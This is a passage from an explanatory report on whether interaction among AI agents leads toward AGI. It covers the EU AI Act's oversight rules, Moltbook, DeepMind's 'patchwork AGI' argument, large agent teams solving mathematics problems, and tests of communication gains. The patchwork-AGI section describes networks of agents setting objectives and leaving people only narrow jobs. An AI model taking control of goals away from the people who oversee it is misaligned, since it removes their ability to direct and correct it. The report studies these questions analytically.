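The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring interaction data. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

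Companies don't have to meet most of the high-risk obligations yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the law moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law also dropped the requirement that companies base their monitoring plans on a European Commission template, which gives companies more freedom but may make their findings harder to compare.

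The Commission's draft guidelines assess an agent as a combined system, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by arguing that each part performs only a minor task. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* adds that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status. Most coding agents and most agents posting on Moltbook would probably still fall outside the category, because it depends on what a system is for.

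Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the EU requires some companies to monitor their AI systems, but that there are no validated methods or agreed metrics for doing so. Rao and colleagues document this lack, but their report doesn't set a standard.

Company safety policies have mostly relied on capability. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set risk thresholds by whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as AI research or earning its own revenue. They object that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none, yet only the second would cross the threshold.

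Auto mode is the clearest case in 2026 of a company using interaction data to change how much its agents may do. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, while advising people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the data it published are about Claude Code. In its February study, the company noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, and that oversight may work differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

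## Whether agent interaction is a path toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although definitions differ. People link it to agent interaction through three claims, which they often conflate. One is that large-scale interaction among agents is a sign that AGI is near. Another is that a network of agents could itself amount to AGI, even if none of its members did. The third is that interaction gives agents abilities that developers wouldn't get by training single models. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, agents might do better mathematics in teams without their network becoming generally intelligent.

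### Early readings of Moltbook

Andrej Karpathy quoted fake screenshots and called Moltbook "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", alluding to a takeoff, a period in which AI would improve extremely fast. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the site a "wright brothers demo" in *Into the mist*, an essay written on 1 February. He pointed out that earlier demonstrations had involved tens or hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands in messy, real-world conditions. He asked what would happen once agents could pay one another, offer people money for tasks, or train on the site's best discussions.

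Clark's comparison of Moltbook to the Wright brothers' flight is mostly a claim about scale and about what might come next. The flight proved that a powered machine could fly, but Clark did not name any problem that Moltbook's agents had solved together.

Sceptics thought that the agents were role-playing and that people had staged the most striking posts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander proposes testing whether the agents' posts have real causes and real effects, instead of asking whether the agents mean what they write. If an agent complains that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site, the post has a real cause if the agent really has that job and complains more when the job goes badly. It has a real effect if the agent later picks different work when its owner offers a choice. Similarly, an agent religion that bans tool use on the Sabbath has a real effect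 if the owners' projects are held up one day a week.

Most of what Alexander found did badly on this test. One agent thanked another for a workflow that had saved it "weeks" of debating software architecture, although agents of its kind had only existed for a few weeks. Agents complained about spammers but never organised against them. A person seemed to have helped with every useful project he saw. The best candidate for a real effect involved an agent called Eudaemon_0, which picked up the Islamic concept of *ikhlas* (sincerity) from another agent and then mentioned it constantly. Alexander suspects that Eudaemon_0 did this because a messaging app its owner had built kept the other agent's words permanently in its prompt.

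He also noticed that agents were much better at founding things than at continuing them, which he connects to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly four hours. OpenClaw's poor memory of the feed seems at least as likely a reason.

Alexander's test is a good way to tell action from pretence, but passing it wouldn't mean that AGI was near. A simple agent that posts about a server failure and then restarts the server would pass. Role-play isn't evidence that AGI is far away either, because a much more capable model might also write lobster scripture on a site full of it.

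### A network of lesser agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the most developed argument that a network of agents could be an AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it.

The argument that interacting agents could lead to AGI starts from the uneven abilities of individual models, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around the model. Because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, businesses have a reason to buy cheaper, specialised agents. Shared communication protocols let these agents find one another and hand over work. A coordinating agent could then send each part of a task to the agent that does it best, and the group could do things that no member could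 do alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, for which one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator writes the summary. They think a patchwork AGI could form without anyone planning it, either gradually or suddenly after somebody introduces a better coordinator. They expect the pace to depend heavily on how cheap and easy it becomes to replace human work with agents.

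The example is less persuasive now than it was in 2025, because its agents differ mainly in their tools, and one current agent can search, read documents and run code. The argument about cost still holds, since even a model that can do everything may be too expensive for routine work. But a network can save money without being able to do anything its best member can't.

Tomašev and colleagues explain how to recognise a patchwork AGI. The network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive abilities. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A network that included people would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow jobs.

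None of this requires the individual agents to be very autonomous. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they can handle. It treats autonomy separately, as a choice about how to deploy a system. Better models make more autonomy possible, but people may still prefer to use a very capable model as a tool. On this view, a model that posts on Moltbook on its own is no closer to AGI than the same model in a chat window. Connecting many such agents could still add something, but finding out would require testing what the group can do.

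### Testing Moltbook as a group

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of this kind. It defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. On Moltbook, the researchers planted "probing agents" that looked like ordinary accounts but posted tasks with known answers, and waited for other agents to respond.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no outside comment | Results on the rest |
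|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark | 2,158 | 98.4% | At least one comment had the right answer on 4 of 35 posts |
| School arithmetic, with the necessary facts split among comments by planted agents | 103 | 90.3% | 12 comments attempted an answer and 11 were right |
| Replying with the next number in a sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments gave the right number |

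Moltbook's agents posted a correct comment on 0.19% of the expert questions, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap arises because most of the question posts on Moltbook got no comments. On the 35 posts that did, Moltbook's agents answered four questions correctly, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions for another comparison, it answered only three correctly, so the difference between it and Moltbook is well within random variation.

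The researchers also ran the two models with their reasoning modes off, so the models' scores weren't the upper bound on a single agent that the researchers assumed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used elsewhere in the study, got 15 of the 35, so Moltbook looks worse when compared with a stronger model.

Four posts received a correct comment, but the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on only three. When the researchers showed nine models the comments that didn't give explicit answers, three models did better on the questions, five did worse and one stayed the same. This isn't surprising, since 76.5% of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

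Li and colleagues blame sparse and shallow interaction rather than a lack of ability. The arithmetic results support this explanation, because the few agents that tried usually combined the scattered facts correctly. The counting results support it less well, because most of the comments were spam or off topic even though the task needed almost no ability. Some of the accounts that replied may therefore have been scripts.

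The probes may also have received less attention than ordinary posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 32% of Moltbook posts got a comment in the week after 5 February, compared with 1.6% of the exam questions. Two thousand exam questions from unfamiliar accounts could easily look like spam, and fewer agents were active by the spring. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) also identifies the structure of interaction as the problem, and reports that 93.5% of posts got no replies. That figure may be a mistake, since *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* had given the same percentage for comments without replies.

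The main conclusion, that a large number of agents isn't enough for collective intelligence, doesn't depend on the exact rate of silence. In their earlier study of socialization on Moltbook, Li and colleagues warned against treating the number of agents or posts as a measure of social development. But neither study shows that a large, better organised group would fail too.

### The agents or the platform

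EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, resembles Moltbook in that anyone's agent can join by following a skill.md file, and agents talk to one another on public forums. But each forum on EinsteinArena is for an open mathematical problem. A program called a verifier scores each submission, and agents can download the best solutions so far. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report new records on 11 of its 15 problems by May.

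One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping in 11 dimensions. The record was 593. The agent alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement of 594 spheres with much less overlap than earlier attempts. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from this arrangement and nearly eliminated the remaining overlaps by replacing the scoring formula with one that was easier to optimise. It then noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them removed the overlaps entirely. The researchers later had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

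This is good evidence that agents can build on one another's work, so the platform probably explains much of Moltbook's poor results. But EinsteinArena also attracts different owners, who want their agents to do mathematics and may have prepared them for it. Operators don't have to identify themselves on the site, so nobody knows how many of the ideas came from people.

The records also vary in importance. The record for the Tammes problem, which is about spreading points over a sphere, rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. Bianchi and colleagues also count a problem related to the prime number theorem among the records, although they say elsewhere that people already knew much better solutions.

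The platform is only part of the explanation, because nothing stopped Moltbook's agents from answering the arithmetic questions, and the ones that tried mostly succeeded. If agents collaborate only when someone gives them a problem and a score, they still depend on people for their aims and are limited more in self-direction than in ability.

### Large agent teams in mathematics

The largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can, and explains how the company's agents found it.

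OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September, running an unreleased model that was still in training. It divided them into groups, gave the groups different versions of several famous problems, and let agents message others in their own group. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

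Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

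These figures give little information about how the agents worked together. The agents produced about 48,000 output tokens per message, so they probably spent most of their effort on their own work unless the messages were extremely long. OpenAI doesn't say what the messages contained, how the agents divided the work, or how many of them contributed to the final proof. It also reports no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate.

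People made several important decisions during the run, including which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both "autonomous" and under the mathematicians' direction. Both descriptions are accurate if autonomy means working without step-by-step supervision, but the agents didn't set the objectives, whereas in a patchwork AGI they would.

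Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail about the roles in a much smaller team. Claude coordinated about 60 sub-agents in an attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The attempt failed, but it raised the minimum proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two sub-agents developed the key ideas, using suggestions from 13 others. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

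The 30 failures look like ordinary parallel search, while the 13 that passed suggestions on look more like collaboration. The project used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August relied on dividing the work. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, agents worked in parallel on a shared tree of statements and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents could follow an existing proof. A team can finish such a project much sooner than one agent, but it may not be able to prove anything that one agent couldn't prove with enough time.

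Some of the year's best results came from people working closely with models. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem by 15 August, before OpenAI's run began. In November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Claude may have used sub-agents for parts of this work, but a mathematician was guiding it.

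The Riemann proof also revived the argument that very powerful AI is near. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work on any task with a definite test, including improving AI. This is a much more serious argument than any based on Moltbook, but it is about how capable the models are and doesn't depend on agents interacting.

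### Interaction or more attempts

A success by 10,000 communicating agents isn't by itself evidence that their communication helped, because one of them might have solved the problem alone. If one agent has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *k* independent agents solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is one in a thousand, at least one of 10,000 independent agents would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent and the real figure would be lower.

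*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for separating the effect of communication from the effect of resources. To credit communication with a gain, researchers must compare the team with non-communicating agents that used at least as many resources. To rule out a gain, they need non-communicating agents that did at least as well with no more resources.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examines, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single answer from a model (67.0% on average) but worse than the majority of five separate answers (74.7%). Across nine studies, 53 of the 123 apparent gains over a single answer disappeared when the comparison was with repeated sampling.

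*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain that is much harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a log of findings, failures and scores.

Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens, so this comparison alone doesn't satisfy Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule. But 33 independent agents were needed to match a team, and they used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team did.

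The teams' advantage is especially clear in one game, LP85. No single agent solved it in 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it in 13 of 20 (65%). Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible rate after 64 failures, five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. Some of the gain may come from telling team members to choose approaches that nobody else had claimed, which spreads out the search without sharing any discoveries.

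Communication didn't always help. Independent agents did better when each had only a small token budget, and teams made less progress than independent agents in seven of the 25 games. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks with less reliable feedback, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues conclude that communication helps when agents have enough computing power and a clear way to check whether another agent's discovery is an improvement.

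Whether agents have different information to share probably explains much of the disagreement with the debate studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same information and no outside source of feedback, their messages can't add information about the answer and can only help the agents make better use of what they already have. Agents playing an unfamiliar game learn different things by trying different moves, so they have something new to tell one another. Programming offers similar opportunities, but the gains can be modest. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), messaging raised coding agents' joint success rate on tasks with contradictory requirements from 19% to 24%, but the agents used more tokens.

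OpenAI could run a similar test at the scale of its Euler project, which needed only about 100 agents. One group could exchange messages freely. Another could have the same model, prompts, tools and token budget but no messages, and a third could receive only the periodic summaries from Codex. Each group would need to attempt several unsolved problems, because a single success or failure per group could easily be luck. OpenAI could also use the existing logs to trace each step of the Navier–Stokes proof back to the agent that first wrote it. This would show whether the proof combined several agents' discoveries. Even if it did, one agent might have made them all with enough time.

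### Teams and better models

Even when interaction improves an agent's abilities, training might provide the same improvement. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it was weak enough at ARC-AGI-3 to leave room for improvement, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily. On that benchmark, teamwork gave an older model some of the success that better models later achieved alone. A team of the newer models might do better still, but a fair test would compare it with the strongest single agent available for the same money.

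The successes also cover a narrow range of tasks, in which agents can measure their progress using proof-checking software, scoring programs or game levels. Without such feedback, groups of agents can do worse than individual agents, as happened with most models in Anthropic's test of pooling scattered facts.

Some evidence suggests that interaction helps agents with more open-ended work. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents that shared their findings about cancer data produced hypotheses that evaluators rated as newer and better than those of comparable agents working independently. But the ratings were subjective, and nobody had tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. A network would need confirmed gains like these in many fields to meet Tomašev and colleagues' criterion for a patchwork AGI.
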